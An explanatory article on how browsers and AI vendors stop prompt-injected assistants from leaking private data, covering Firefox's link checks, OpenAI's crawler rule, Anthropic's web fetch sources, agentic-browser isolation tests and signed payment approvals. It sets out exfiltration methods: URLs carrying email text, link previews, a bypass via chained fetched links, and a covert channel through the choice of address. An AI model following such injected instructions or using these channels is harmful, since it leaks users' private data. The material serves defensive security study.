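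The rule is a poor test of what the user has seen, but it blocks a serious attack. Suppose hidden text in the recipe has led the assistant to read the inbox. If the text then tells the assistant to leak an email through an address on the attacker's site, Firefox will refuse to open that address because it isn't in an open tab or on the list. Firefox would also refuse the address of a page the user mentioned if the stolen words were added to it, because the page-reading tool compares complete addresses without the ledger's normalization.

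Firefox is also right not to trust an address just because it appeared on a page the assistant has read. Anthropic's web fetch tool had a similar rule about exact addresses, and Willison (2026) describes how a researcher got around it using links inside fetched pages.

Firefox also blocks harmless links. A public recipe is enough to raise both flags, and the assistant then can't follow the recipe's link to the original version. This makes it worse at research that involves moving from page to page, but the user can still open the pages she wants it to read.

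Web search is exempt from the rule, so the assistant may run a search even when both flags are set. Mozilla's developers explain in a comment that they assume the search provider is trusted. For the first message in a conversation, Firefox searches for exactly what the user typed and discards any query the model wrote. For later messages, the model writes the query.

Injected text could therefore get the assistant to include part of an email in a search. Sending it to the search company is less dangerous than sending it to an attacker, but the user wouldn't have agreed to that either. Firefox limits the assistant to one search per message and loads the results in a tab the user can see, but she can notice the query there only after Firefox has sent it.

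## Links the assistant displays and links it may open

Firefox's rule for the page-reading tool covers only pages the assistant opens itself. An assistant can also put a link in its reply for the user to open.

Suppose hidden text in the stew recipe has led the assistant to read the user's inbox and then end its answer with a link labelled "the original version". The link's address points to an attacker's site and ends with the subject line of an email from her plumber. She sees only the label in the chat, and if she clicks it, her browser sends the subject line to the site. A rule about which links the assistant may open doesn't prevent this, because the assistant hasn't opened the link.

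Some programs, including messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram, load links to preview them without waiting for a click. The security firm PromptArmor warns that these previews can leak data when people talk to an agent through such an app. It found that the AI agent OpenClaw was exposed in this way by default when used through Telegram. The data can leak before the user has read the message.

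Firefox checks links that the assistant displays. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for addresses that their software loads on its own.

### How Firefox decides which links work

Mozilla's developers finished the link check for Firefox 150. They describe it in Mozilla's *Add rendering-layer URL validation for AI Window chat messages*:

1. Firefox sends the chat page a list of trusted addresses, taken from the ledger, when a conversation opens and again when the user mentions a new page.
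2. Links in the assistant's reply start out disabled.
3. The chat page looks for each link's address in the list. If it finds the address, it makes the link clickable.
4. If it doesn't, the label stays as ordinary text, with the full address after it in parentheses.

In the example, the user would see "the original version" followed by the attacker's address, which ends with the subject line. She could still copy the address and open it, but the label would no longer hide the private text.

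Mozilla originally planned to check the model's raw text before it reached the chat page. Language models usually format their replies in markdown, which writes a link as a label in square brackets followed by an address in parentheses. The security software would have searched the text for markdown links, HTML links, images and bare addresses, then rewritten any untrusted ones. In an early version, the reply would have gone through unchanged if the check broke.

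This plan was flawed because two programs would interpret the same text. The security software would determine what to check, but a separate program, ProseMirror, would determine what became a link on the screen. Mozilla calls this a "two-parser conflict". If the model produced untidy markdown that the security software treated as ordinary text but ProseMirror turned into a link, the link would work unchecked. An attacker who could influence the model's text might look for such cases. To rule them out, the security software would have to reproduce every quirk of ProseMirror.

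In January 2026, the developers therefore moved the check to the rendered page, the formatted version the user sees. The links already exist at that point, so Firefox can check exactly what she can click. The April 2026 code also separately checked the raw text for links, but that check only logged a warning when the assistant cited an address that wasn't on its list.

At first, the chat page had to check the links in each message with the main part of the browser, which delayed them. Firefox removed the delay by sending the chat page a copy of the list in advance. An address that has expired from the ledger might stay clickable until Firefox sends a new copy.

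The link check is also looser than Mozilla's policy for tools, because it combines the ledgers of all tabs in the session, not just those of the current and mentioned tabs. A comment in Mozilla's code describes this as "more permissive". The looser check is easier to justify for links, because the user has to click before anything loads.

The code that opens a clicked link checks only that the address starts with http or https. It doesn't look the address up in the ledger again, so the protection depends on the chat page having disabled the right links. Mozilla's code then opens the page in a normal tab, where the site can recognise the user by her cookies.

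Displaying a link doesn't add its address to the trusted list. If it did, the assistant could make an address trusted just by putting it in a reply.

### A harmless link that didn't match

Because Firefox compares complete addresses, one different character can disable a link. Mozilla's *URLs unexpectedly unfurl in certain cases* describes an example that gregtatum found on Wikipedia's philosophy page. The page links to an article called "Value (ethics and social sciences)", but when the assistant gave the same link in the chat, Firefox treated it as unseen and displayed the full address as text.

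The address on the page had ordinary parentheses, but in the chat they had become %28 and %29, the codes for those characters. Both versions lead to the same article, but Firefox's normalization doesn't convert these codes, so the addresses didn't match. gregtatum noticed the problem with a few other links on the page and suggested checking Wikipedia more widely.

The bug report also suggests what Firefox counts as seen. gregtatum evidently expected the link to work because it was on the open page, which suggests that the trusted list can include a page's links as well as its address. A long Wikipedia article has hundreds of links, and few readers look at all of them.

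gregtatum didn't establish where the codes came from. One possible source is the conversion of addresses into markdown, where an unpaired parenthesis can cut an address short. By June 2026, Mozilla's code converted parentheses inside markdown links only if they didn't pair up, and a comment gave Wikipedia as an example of addresses to leave alone.

Mozilla had also stopped relying on the model to copy addresses. Firefox gives the model a short label such as GITHUB_COM_1 in place of an address, then puts the original address back when the model uses the label in a reply. According to Mozilla's *Create a mochitest to test that URL contents are omitted*, long addresses can confuse the model, require more processing and give attackers another place to hide instructions. Labels should also prevent some mismatches, because the model no longer has to write out the address. gregtatum thought the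 labels might have fixed the Wikipedia problem but wanted someone to check.

The labels were still in Mozilla's code in December 2026. They don't replace the link check, since the model can still write out an address of its own.

Mozilla could avoid more false alarms by comparing addresses less strictly, but any part of an address that the comparison ignores could carry private data, as tracking parameters can.

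### Addresses that a crawler has already found

OpenAI's rule, published in January 2026, depends on whether an address was already public. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that explores the web and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to have been made up to carry data from a particular conversation.

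Before an agent loads an address automatically, OpenAI's software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. If the address is there, the agent can load it. Otherwise, the software either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user that the link is unverified and might share data from the conversation with another site. The warning displays the address and lets the user copy or open it.

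The index holds complete addresses, so finding a site's home page there doesn't clear the site's other addresses. The attacker's link would fail even if the crawler had visited the rest of the attacker's site, because the crawler couldn't have found an address ending in the plumber's subject line. Harmless addresses can also fail, since a page published an hour ago or a document shared by private link may well be missing from the index.

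OpenAI gives more detail in a technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* is a commentary by a security researcher who reported a leak of this kind to OpenAI in early 2023. OpenAI added its first protection that December but didn't explain how it decided which addresses were safe. The researcher later found ways around it, and found that the macOS and iOS apps lacked it.

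The researcher considers the new rule a significant improvement, though it only helps in features whose developers remember to use it. As the researcher understands it, ChatGPT also treats any address the user enters in a message as safe for the rest of the session. This exception resembles a Firefox mention because the user supplies the target and the permission continues after the request.

### Addresses already in the conversation

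Anthropic's web fetch tool, which developers can add to programs built on Claude, has a rule based on where an address came from. Anthropic lists three permitted sources:

- the user's messages
- the results of tools that the developer's own program runs
- the results of earlier web searches and fetches

When the tool came out in September 2025, Willison (2025) had hoped for a stricter rule that let it open only links from the user's own messages, so the user would have chosen every target. Under the actual rule, anyone whose page Claude has fetched can also choose a target.

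Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, a later Chinese version of the documentation, adds that an address doesn't count if it has appeared only in Claude's output. As in Firefox, displaying a link doesn't authorize the assistant to open it. By default, however, the results of the developer's tools count even if they repeat something Claude wrote, as when an error message quotes Claude's command. Claude could therefore make up an address, have a tool repeat it, and be allowed to fetch it. Developers can prevent this by excluding some or all of their tools as sources.

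The tool also refuses addresses longer than 250 characters and those that appear to contain a password or an API key, a code that gives a program access to a service. It allows a password or key that appeared in the user's message or the developer's standing instructions. This check can catch a stolen password, but not the stolen subject line of an email, which doesn't look like a password or key.

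Claude's chat app had a similar rule, which let it open links found in pages it had already fetched. Willison describes how Ayush Paul used this to get the app to reveal a user's name, home city and employer by leading it through a series of links on a specially built site. In response, Anthropic stopped the app from following links found in fetched pages. In November 2026, the developer documentation still listed fetched pages as a permitted source of links, but developers could exclude them.

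### One private address under three rules

The address ending in the plumber's subject line fails all three tests. Firefox displays it as text because it isn't on the trusted list. ChatGPT doesn't load it automatically because the crawler hasn't found it. Claude's web fetch tool won't fetch it because it hasn't appeared in a permitted source.

The rules differ more on other addresses:

| Address | Firefox: clickable in the chat? | ChatGPT: loads automatically? | Claude's web fetch tool: allowed? |
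|---|---|---|---|
| Made up by the assistant, with private text in it | No, displayed as text | No, another site or a warning | No |
| Linked from a public page the assistant has read | Yes, if on the trusted list | Yes, if the crawler has found it | Yes, by default |
| Supplied by the user, such as a shared document | Yes, if she mentioned the page | Probably, if she entered the address | Yes, if it is in her message |
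| An existing page on the attacker's site, chosen to convey private data | Yes, if on the trusted list | Yes, if the crawler has found it | Yes, if it appeared in a permitted source |

Claude's web fetch rule limits what Claude fetches, not what happens to a link in Claude's reply. If a developer's program makes that link clickable, or a messaging app previews it, any private data in the link can still get out.

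### What the choice of an address can reveal

The last row of the table shows a weakness that all three rules share. None of the addresses contains private data, but the choice between them can still reveal some.

Suppose the attacker has two ordinary pages, and the hidden text tells the assistant to open one if the user is expecting a plumber and the other if she isn't. Both addresses may be on every list. The attacker checks which page received a visit and learns the answer to a yes-or-no question, which is one bit. Four pages can convey two bits, and eight can convey three. A choice among n addresses can convey up to log₂(n) bits, so 1,000 addresses can convey up to about 9.97 bits, or roughly the answers to ten yes-or-no questions.

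A series of k choices, each among n addresses, can convey up to k × log₂(n) bits. Two choices among 1,000 addresses have 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 possible outcomes, which is also the number of possible six-digit login codes, so two page loads could reveal a whole code.

This is an upper limit, because the attacker usually sees only visits to sites they control. If they control m of the permitted addresses, one choice reveals at most log₂(m + 1) bits, where the extra 1 covers the case in which none of their pages gets a visit. If nearly all the permitted addresses belong to Wikipedia and the user's bank, a single choice reveals very little. The attacker also needs the model to follow the hidden instructions accurately.

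How easily an attacker could use this channel depends on the rule:

- In Firefox, 20 full ledgers of 1,000 addresses each would let the link check accept 20,000 addresses, or about 14.3 bits per choice. But the user has to click a link each time.
- In ChatGPT, the attacker's pages must already be in the crawler's index. Embrace The Red points out that a large website or blog may already have enough indexed pages, and that OpenAI's paper acknowledges the problem. The agent can load these pages without a click.
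- With Claude's web fetch tool, the attacker's page can supply the list of links itself, and each page that Claude fetches can supply more.

Halving the list of addresses removes only one bit per choice, whereas halving the number of page loads halves the total number of bits. Developers can limit how many pages Claude fetches in each turn, though Anthropic sets no limit by default. With 1,000 addresses and a limit of five pages, the total is about 50 bits per turn, enough for about ten random letters, and the count restarts with the next turn.

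Embrace The Red also suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. This would help if the attacker had only a few pages and needed to reuse them. With 1,000 addresses, it would do almost nothing to protect the login code, since there are still 999,000 possible sequences of two different addresses.

### Guarantees and warnings

OpenAI's rule is meant only to prevent an agent from "quietly" leaking a user's data through a web address it fetches. It doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. If the user opens an unverified link, the data still leaks, but OpenAI has at least warned her about the risk first.

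The web fetch rule is stricter about made-up addresses because there is no warning for the user to click past. Still, Anthropic warns that some risk remains and advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. It suggests that developers concerned about leaks limit the tool to known safe sites or turn it off. Firefox's link check comes with a narrower guarantee, that links outside the trusted list won't be clickable in the chat.

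OpenAI objects to strict lists of trusted sites partly because frequent warnings train people to click through without thinking. Its own warning could have the same effect if too many harmless addresses are missing from the index. OpenAI doesn't give figures for how often the warning appears or how often users open the link anyway.

Firefox doesn't offer a button to click through, and copying an address takes more effort than clicking a link. But if harmless Wikipedia links often appear as plain text, users may decide the plain text means nothing and start copying addresses routinely.

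The web fetch tool reports a refused address to Claude instead of asking the user. The user can get past the refusal by putting the address in a message. Normally she has chosen that address herself, but she may be pasting one that Claude has just displayed, perhaps because Claude asked her to. The rule would then treat an address the attacker chose as one the user supplied.

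## Which open sites other browser agents may read and act on

Before an attack can leak data through a link, the agent has to read something private, and another open tab is an easy place to find it. Under Firefox's decision table, the assistant can read any page open in a Smart Window. Other browsers have different rules, so whether an agent can read the same tab can depend on the browser.

Without an agent, the same-origin policy stops the recipe page's code from reading the webmail or the mail site's cookies. The policy also applies to an iframe, which displays one page inside another. An advert in an iframe and the recipe page around it can't read each other unless they explicitly allow it, even though they appear on the same screen.

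An agent that reads every open tab undoes this separation between sites, because the same-origin policy restricts only the code in web pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) conclude in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that the separation is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

### Chrome's two sets of origins

In December 2025, Parker described a design that would restore some of the separation in Chrome. For each task, the browser keeps two sets of origins. The agent may read pages from the first set, and it may also click and type on pages from the second, smaller set.

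In Parker's shopping example, the recipe site could be in the first set and the grocer's site in the second. Hidden text in the recipe might still get the agent to try to post the user's address in the recipe's comments, but Chrome would block this because the agent may not type on that site. The user's webmail would be in neither set, so Chrome wouldn't send its contents to the model. It would also leave out any iframe whose origin isn't in the sets, such as an advert.

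The model that plans the agent's steps can propose a new origin but can't add it. A separate gating function decides whether the origin is relevant to the task. This function isn't given the content of web pages, so hidden text can't influence it directly, though the text could still influence the model's proposals. Chrome makes the same check when a page itself sends the agent to a new origin. If the model generated the address, Chrome also requires it to be a known public address, much as OpenAI does.

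Pages the user has chosen to share are exempt from the relevance test. The agent may use their content, but the gating function must still approve its going anywhere new. Sharing the recipe tab lets the agent read the recipe but doesn't approve the sites that page links to.

The first version Google released tracked only the origins where the agent could act, and had no separate list of those it could read.

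### What Chrome's code checks

Google builds Chrome from Chromium, an open-source project, so part of the current mechanism is public. The code in Chromium (2025) includes a check that runs when the agent is about to move to another page:

1. Chrome looks for a rule set by the user's employer, then for an entry in its own lists of allowed and blocked moves. Either can settle the matter.
2. If neither does, Chrome allows a move within the same origin.
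3. For a different origin, it checks a list of sensitive sites. If the site is on the list, Chrome asks the user, unless she has already approved that origin.
4. If the site isn't sensitive, Chrome allows it if the agent has already interacted with that origin or has instructions from Google's server to do so.
5. Any other origin is new. Depending on the settings, Chrome asks the user, asks Google's server, or lets the agent continue.

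By June 2026, Chromium's default settings let the agent continue at the fifth step. Another setting, also on by default, lets the agent's own tool requests implicitly approve new origins, according to comments in Chromium. Google can change such settings for some users without changing the code, so a particular user's settings may differ from the defaults.

With these defaults, an agent working on the stew could move to the webmail site unless one of the lists covered it. This check wouldn't depend on whether email is relevant to the stew. Chrome also has a second model that compares each proposed action with the user's request and can veto it. That safeguard relies on a model's judgement of each action, whereas the design in Parker's post also has the browser enforce a list.

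The settings file also has an option to hide iframes from other sites in the screenshots the agent receives. The option is part of a screenshot feature that was off by default.

Google has meanwhile made the agent available to more people. In January 2026, it launched auto browse, which clicks and types for the user (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). Since July, another Google agent, Gemini Spark, has been able to work through Chrome with the user's logged-in accounts and saved credentials if she permits it (Sood, *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*, 2026). In December, Google extended auto browse to a cheaper subscription in the US and India (McNeal, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, 2026).

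Google's description of the limit has changed less. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a post for business customers, still describes an agent confined to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task". It doesn't mention separate sets of origins for reading and acting.

### A test of seven browsers

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browser agents in late January and early February 2026. They built small websites on two domains and filled them with facts about a fictional Alice. One page had the sentence "I like cats" and an iframe in which Alice liked horses. A page in another tab mentioned koalas. An agent that mentioned horses when asked about the first page had read the iframe.

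Other pages worked the same way. One listed pigs or cows depending on the visitor's cookies, included donkeys in a hidden part of the page, and placed fish far enough down that the user would have to scroll to see them. The researchers also tested whether agents could read text typed into a form, including a password, and whether they would type into a form themselves.

They recorded a "yes" if the agent did something even once, and tried at least three times in new chats before recording a "no". A "yes" is therefore firmer evidence, because a "no" might only mean that the model declined that particular request. The main results for reading and acting were:

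| Agent | Reads an iframe from another origin | Reads another open tab from a different origin | Types into a page at the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | If the user adds the tab | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | After permission to enter agent mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | If the user adds the tab | Yes, with auto browse |
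| Claude for Chrome | Yes | If the user adds the tab | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox's chatbot sidebar | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

Chrome's result for iframes fits Parker's account of the first version, which didn't yet track what the agent could read. Edge's Copilot didn't appear to detect that a page contained an iframe, yet it freely read other tabs from unrelated sites. The four agents that read no iframes skipped even those from the page's own origin, so they were stricter than the same-origin policy in that respect.

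Every agent read the version of a page meant for the logged-in user, although Atlas's agent mode did so only in its logged-in setting. Every agent also read text that was scrolled out of view. Atlas and Claude for Chrome also read the hidden donkeys, and Atlas's agent mode and Claude for Chrome could read a password displayed as dots. A user who lets one of these agents read a page because she is looking at it may be giving it text she has never seen.

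The researchers then tested whether a page could exploit this access. In Atlas's agent mode, they got the agent to copy text from an iframe into a form on the surrounding page, which sent it to a server they controlled. An iframe could also obtain text from the page around it. This second attack is more worrying, because pages with private content often restrict which sites can embed them, while many ordinary pages contain third-party adverts.

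Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the access needed for the same attack, but the researchers, who hadn't tried to develop sophisticated prompt injections, didn't find one that worked on them. In a separate demonstration, Claude for Chrome followed instructions from a cross-origin iframe to change a page, but only after the user confirmed. Claude for Chrome can also run its own code inside pages, which none of the other agents did, so a successful injection against it could do more damage.

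OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection. Brave, Google and Microsoft responded to the reports they received. The paper ends by recommending that users avoid agentic browsers for now. The researchers' April 2026 FAQ is milder and advises caution, especially with Claude for Chrome. In it, Roesner and Kohlbrenner rate Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but more secure.

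### What opening or sharing a tab permits

Suppose the user is viewing the recipe, with her webmail open in a second tab, and asks the assistant how many people the stew will feed. In early 2026, Copilot in Edge could read her inbox because the tab was open. Brave, Chrome and Claude for Chrome required her to add the tab to her request. Comet's agent could read other tabs from the same origin as the recipe, but not the inbox.

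Atlas read only the tab in front of the user. To get around this limit, it suggested visiting each tab in turn, asking about it, and then asking about both. This worked unreliably, and the agent sometimes mixed in facts from other pages. Firefox's chatbot sidebar had the narrowest rule. When the user clicked a button to summarize a page, Firefox put the page's text into a prompt she could read in the chat.

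Firefox's newer Smart Window is closer to Edge in what it may read. Its assistant can read a tab if it is open, and mentioning a page mainly keeps it available after the tab closes. In Chrome, the assistant can read a second tab only after the user adds it with the equivalent of a mention. Someone who learned in Chrome that the assistant reads only what she adds would be wrong about both Edge and Smart Window.

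An agent may also use information from outside the tabs it can read, because some products carry information from one chat to another. Near the end of the tests, Comet listed seven animals that Alice liked, citing past conversations and pages the researchers had visited. Atlas and Chrome also drew on chat history across tabs, at least sometimes. If the user once asked such an agent about an email, the agent might still use that email in a later chat about stew, even after the user closed the webmail tab.

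Chat history can also carry false information. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a user who visits a fake bank site that lists a false phone number. The agent might recognise the site as fake, but later give her that number when she asks how to call her bank. This can happen without prompt injection, since the agent only needs to have read the page.

### From an open tab to permission

Designers have good reasons to start from what is already open. Berschadski argues that the browser holds the context of an employee's working day, including shared tabs, open documents and the web applications in use. An agent with that context can reconcile invoices from several billing sites without the user explaining at length where to find them, and it is less likely to pick the wrong page than if it had to search.

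An assistant that can't see what its user sees is also frustrating. A participant raised this at a meeting of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, according to the draft minutes in *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025). A user who asks about something on her screen and learns that the assistant can't read it will probably think the product is broken.

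These reasons support using open tabs to work out what the user means. If she asks about "the headphones I have open", the list of tabs is the obvious place to look. The same reasons give much weaker support for letting the agent read every tab on the list. People leave tabs open as reminders, while waiting for something, or because they forgot about them, and the assistant can't tell which just from seeing that a tab is open.

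The user may not have opened the tab herself. A site can open a new tab when she clicks on something, and some agents open tabs themselves. If an agent may read any open tab, a website or the agent itself can add to what the agent may read.

Sharing a tab avoids most of these problems but requires one more action from the user. The early 2026 results suggest that this extra step is acceptable, since Brave, Chrome and Claude for Chrome all required it. Edge's rule was harder to justify, although the damage was limited because Copilot could not type into pages or click on them. An attacker would have needed another way to get the data out, such as a link in the reply.

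Chrome's relevance test is meant to improve on both rules, since it could exclude the webmail from a task about stew without asking the user. But relevance does not imply permission. If the user's sister had once emailed her a stew recipe, the inbox would be relevant, but the user might still not want an agent in it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also find it unclear how Chrome decides what is relevant and how well the decision would withstand malicious input.

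An origin can also cover much more than the page she has in mind. It doesn't include the part of an address after the host and port, so an online document service may keep all her documents under one origin. If Chrome added that origin so the agent could read her shopping list, the set would cover her tax records too.

### Deciding on the sites beforehand

The security firm Trail of Bits would extend the same-origin policy to agents without any judgement of relevance. Under the rule proposed in Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the browser keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat:

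- With no origins on the list, the agent may send requests anywhere.
- With one, it may send requests only to that origin.
- With two or more, it may send none, because the browser can't tell which origin influenced the model.

This rule is easy to enforce, and it would stop the recipe page from using the agent to reach the inbox. It would also stop the agent from comparing recipes on two sites if it had to fetch them one after the other, because after reading the first it could contact only that site. Parker's shopping agent would likewise be unable to go from the recipe to the grocer's site. Trail of Bits presents the rule as a long-term idea that needs more research. Firefox is more permissive and lets the assistant go on to any page the user has opened or mentioned.

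Participants at the W3C meeting discussed settling the list of sites at the start. One suggested a fixed "outer envelope" for each request, a set of sites where the agent could act, with further protections inside it. Another proposed that the user confirm, at the start of a task or part of one, that the agent may read and act in, for example, her email, while it stays logged out everywhere else. In the stew case, the agent could not then read or act in the webmail, even with the tab open, because it would not be logged in there.

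The user would answer a question about specific sites before the agent had read anything from strangers, which is about the best time to ask. But she would have to know in advance which sites the task needs. If she had to approve additions along the way, she would face more questions, and one participant called confirmation fatigue the biggest problem with keeping a human involved.

Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Google's engineers for agents that control a browser from outside. The proposal would change WebDriver BiDi, a software-testing protocol that gives a program almost unlimited control of the browser. In a new "restricted session", the agent would start with only default permissions and have to request more. A list would set out which origins it may visit, which commands it may send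 and which events it may receive, for the whole session or for particular tabs. The browser could mark the tabs an agent is using and let the user pause the agent or withdraw its permissions.

Permission for a single tab would fit what the user has in mind better than permission for an origin. The work is at an early stage, though, and the engineers have found that if an agent may click on a page, the protocol can't distinguish an ordinary button from one that deletes something.

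The same gap affects any limit based on sites, because strangers can write on sites that also hold the user's private data. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram account, and when the account's user asked for a summary, the agent followed the message's instructions and leaked contact names or parts of other messages. In the webmail, an attacker's email and the plumber's reply have the same origin. If the user had asked the agent to answer her email, the agent could forward the plumber's reply to the attacker from her own account, even if Chrome kept every other site off its lists.

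## Confirmed previews: tying an approval to one action

Because a confirmation prompt covers a single action, it can stop actions that a list of permitted sites can't, such as an agent forwarding the plumber's email from the user's own webmail. The user sees the message and its recipient, then decides whether the agent may send it.

Her approval is worth little if the agent can then do something else. Suppose she has chosen a stew recipe and asks an agent that can click and pay to order the fish from a fishmonger's website. The order goes through four steps:

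1. The agent proposes an action, such as paying €31.40. The model writes the proposal, using details from web pages.
2. A program builds the preview. It may copy the shop's name and the total into a fixed form, or display a summary that the model wrote.
3. The user accepts or refuses the preview as it stands.
4. A program carries out the action, often by clicking a button on a page that the shop controls.

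The details of an action can change at any point before the agent carries it out. A summary may omit the delivery charge. The page may update its price while the user is still reading the prompt. If the program tells the model only that the user agreed, the model has to write the action again and may write it differently. A script on the page can also alter the order just before the click.

### What you see is what you sign

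Designers of digital signatures faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A digital signature is a code that software computes from a file and a secret key, which lets others check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. "What you see is what you sign" is the requirement that a signature commit people only to what they saw. An early design, *What You See is What Gets Signed*, was meant to add a person's signature only to a document they could see, and only with their consent.

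A valid signature doesn't guarantee this. Alsaid and Mitchell explain in *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures* that whoever writes a contract can include a macro, a small program that later changes what the document displays. The file stays the same, so the signature remains valid. Even without a macro, a computer that substitutes one font for another can change what a document appears to say.

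One remedy is to ban macros, though some documents don't work without them. Another is to sign a picture of the document, which is faithful but harder to reuse and takes more bandwidth. Alsaid and Mitchell propose that the program that created the document also produce a static version for signing. They acknowledge that malicious software could still change the document after the user views it and before she signs, and suggest using one application for both steps to reduce that risk.

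Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, object that the slogan can't be literally true. Nobody sees the bits they sign, only one presentation of them. The researchers would first make sure that the display and the signing software receive the same bits. They then require that the signer and anyone who later checks the signature see presentations with the same meaning:

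F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

Here doc is the file, F_S is everything the signer's computer does to display it, F_V is the same for the computer of the person checking, and ≡ means "has the same meaning as". The two presentations can look different as long as they have the same meaning. For example, a faxed order is still valid if the copy is blurry but complete and unambiguous.

With an agent, the second reader is usually the software that carries out the action. If the order contains the number 3140, the preview may treat it as cents and display €31.40, while the payment software treats it as euros. The user then approves a payment of €31.40 and the software sends €3,140, even though the preview and the payment software received the same data.

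A program can meet the requirement in four steps:

1. Fix the action's exact parameters, such as the shop, items, quantities, total, currency, card and delivery address, so that the model can no longer edit them.
2. Build the preview from those parameters with a fixed template.
3. Bind the approval to them. The program computes a hash, a short code that in practice changes whenever the data changes, and stores it with the approval. It also adds an expiry time and a unique number, so that the approval works only once.
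4. Compute the hash again from the action that is about to run, and refuse if it differs.

The program runs action a′ only if H(a′) = H(a), where a is the action in the preview and H is the hash function.

The hash protects only the details it includes. If the designer leaves out the delivery address, an attacker can redirect the fish and the check will still pass. The check can also protect an address the user never saw, if the hash includes the address but the preview doesn't display it.

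### An order whose price changes

Suppose the basket contains cod for €18.00 and mussels for €7.40, and delivery costs €6.00. The preview shows a total of €31.40, and the user confirms at 17:58. At 18:00 the €6.00 delivery slot closes, and the shop moves the order to a €9.00 slot, which raises the total to €34.40.

If the approval covers only a click on "Place order", the agent clicks and the user pays €3.00 more than she agreed to. The click would pass a check, because the agent pressed the right button.

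If the program has bound the approval to the total, the hashes no longer match and the program refuses to proceed. It can then display the new order, preferably with the delivery charge marked, and let the user decide whether to pay another €3.00 for the fish.

The browser check that Irshad and colleagues propose would catch a price that has changed on the page. But the shop's server determines the charge, and it could change the price after the browser's last check. To prevent that, the shop or the bank has to receive the approved amount and refuse any other.

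If an approval requires an exact match, the user would have to confirm again even if delivery became €1.00 cheaper. She could instead approve a payment of up to €35.00, and the €34.40 order would go through without another confirmation. That is reasonable if the prompt displayed the limit, but if it displayed only the expected price, she never agreed to the extra €3.00 that the limit allows.

### The European rule on amount and payee

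European law already requires this kind of link for many electronic payments. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) sets rules for strong customer authentication, in which a payer proves her identity with, for example, her phone and a password. This produces an authentication code for the payment. The regulation also requires dynamic linking for remote payments because they carry a higher risk of fraud.

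Article 5, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, sets out four conditions:

- The payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code must be specific to the amount and payee she agreed to.
- The code that the provider accepts must correspond to that original amount and payee.
- Any change to the amount or the payee must invalidate the code.

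Providers must also protect the information displayed to the payer throughout the process, so the rule covers the preview as well as the code. The Commission does not require a particular technology, but mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possibilities.

In the fish order, a code for €31.40 would not authorize a payment of €34.40. The payment provider checks this, so the protection doesn't depend on the agent behaving well.

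But Article 5 ties the code only to the amount and the payee. If the shop replaced the cod with a cheaper fish and kept the total the same, the code would still be valid. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the list of payees. Read literally, the rule would let €20 for the fishmonger and €10 for the greengrocer change to €10 for the fishmonger and €20 for the greengrocer without invalidating the code.

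If the final amount isn't known in advance, the code has to be specific to the maximum the payer agreed to, like the €35.00 limit. The regulation also allows exemptions for low-value purchases, repeated payments to the same payee and payments that the provider rates as low risk, so a small order of fish might not need a code.

### Signed mandates for shopping agents

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) ties the approval to the whole order. It is a set of rules for how agents, shops and payment companies exchange proof of what a user authorized. Its designers consider prompt injection infeasible to prevent, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. One of its principles, "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", rules out inferring consent from open tabs, as browsers do.

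The proof consists of mandates, which are signed records of what the user approved. A checkout mandate covers what she is buying. A payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card or other means of payment. If the user is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills the basket, and the shop signs the resulting order.
2. The agent writes the contents of both mandates. Each includes a hash of the shop's signed order, which links the two.
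3. A "trusted surface" displays the contents to the user. This can be a wallet app, a browser or part of the agent's own app, but AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids running it with a language model.
4. The user approves, for example with a face scan, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
5. The wallet or other company that supplies the payment details checks the payment mandate, and the shop checks the checkout mandate against the current basket. If either check fails, the purchase doesn't go ahead.

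When the delivery charge rises to €9.00, the shop has to sign a new order with a different hash, so the old mandates no longer match it. The shop's check would also detect the cheaper fish, because the signed order lists the items.

The agent still writes what the user is asked to sign, so the user depends on the trusted surface to show it accurately. One sample request in the documentation, for a pet rabbit, describes the purchase twice. The text for the screen gives the price as "USD 150.00", and the data for signing gives it as 15000 cents. If a trusted surface displayed the text without checking it against the data, an agent could show the user a low price and put a high one in the mandate.

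The documentation also has an example of the units problem. It defines a payment's upper limit as a whole number of cents, but one sample gives the limit as 100.50. A program following the definition might reject that number or read it as about one dollar, while a person would probably read it as $100.50.

According to AP2's specification, the mandates can serve in a dispute as evidence of what the user "saw". The signature is good evidence that someone unlocked the device and approved the order, but much weaker evidence that they read the list of items. It could still be used against someone who approved carelessly.

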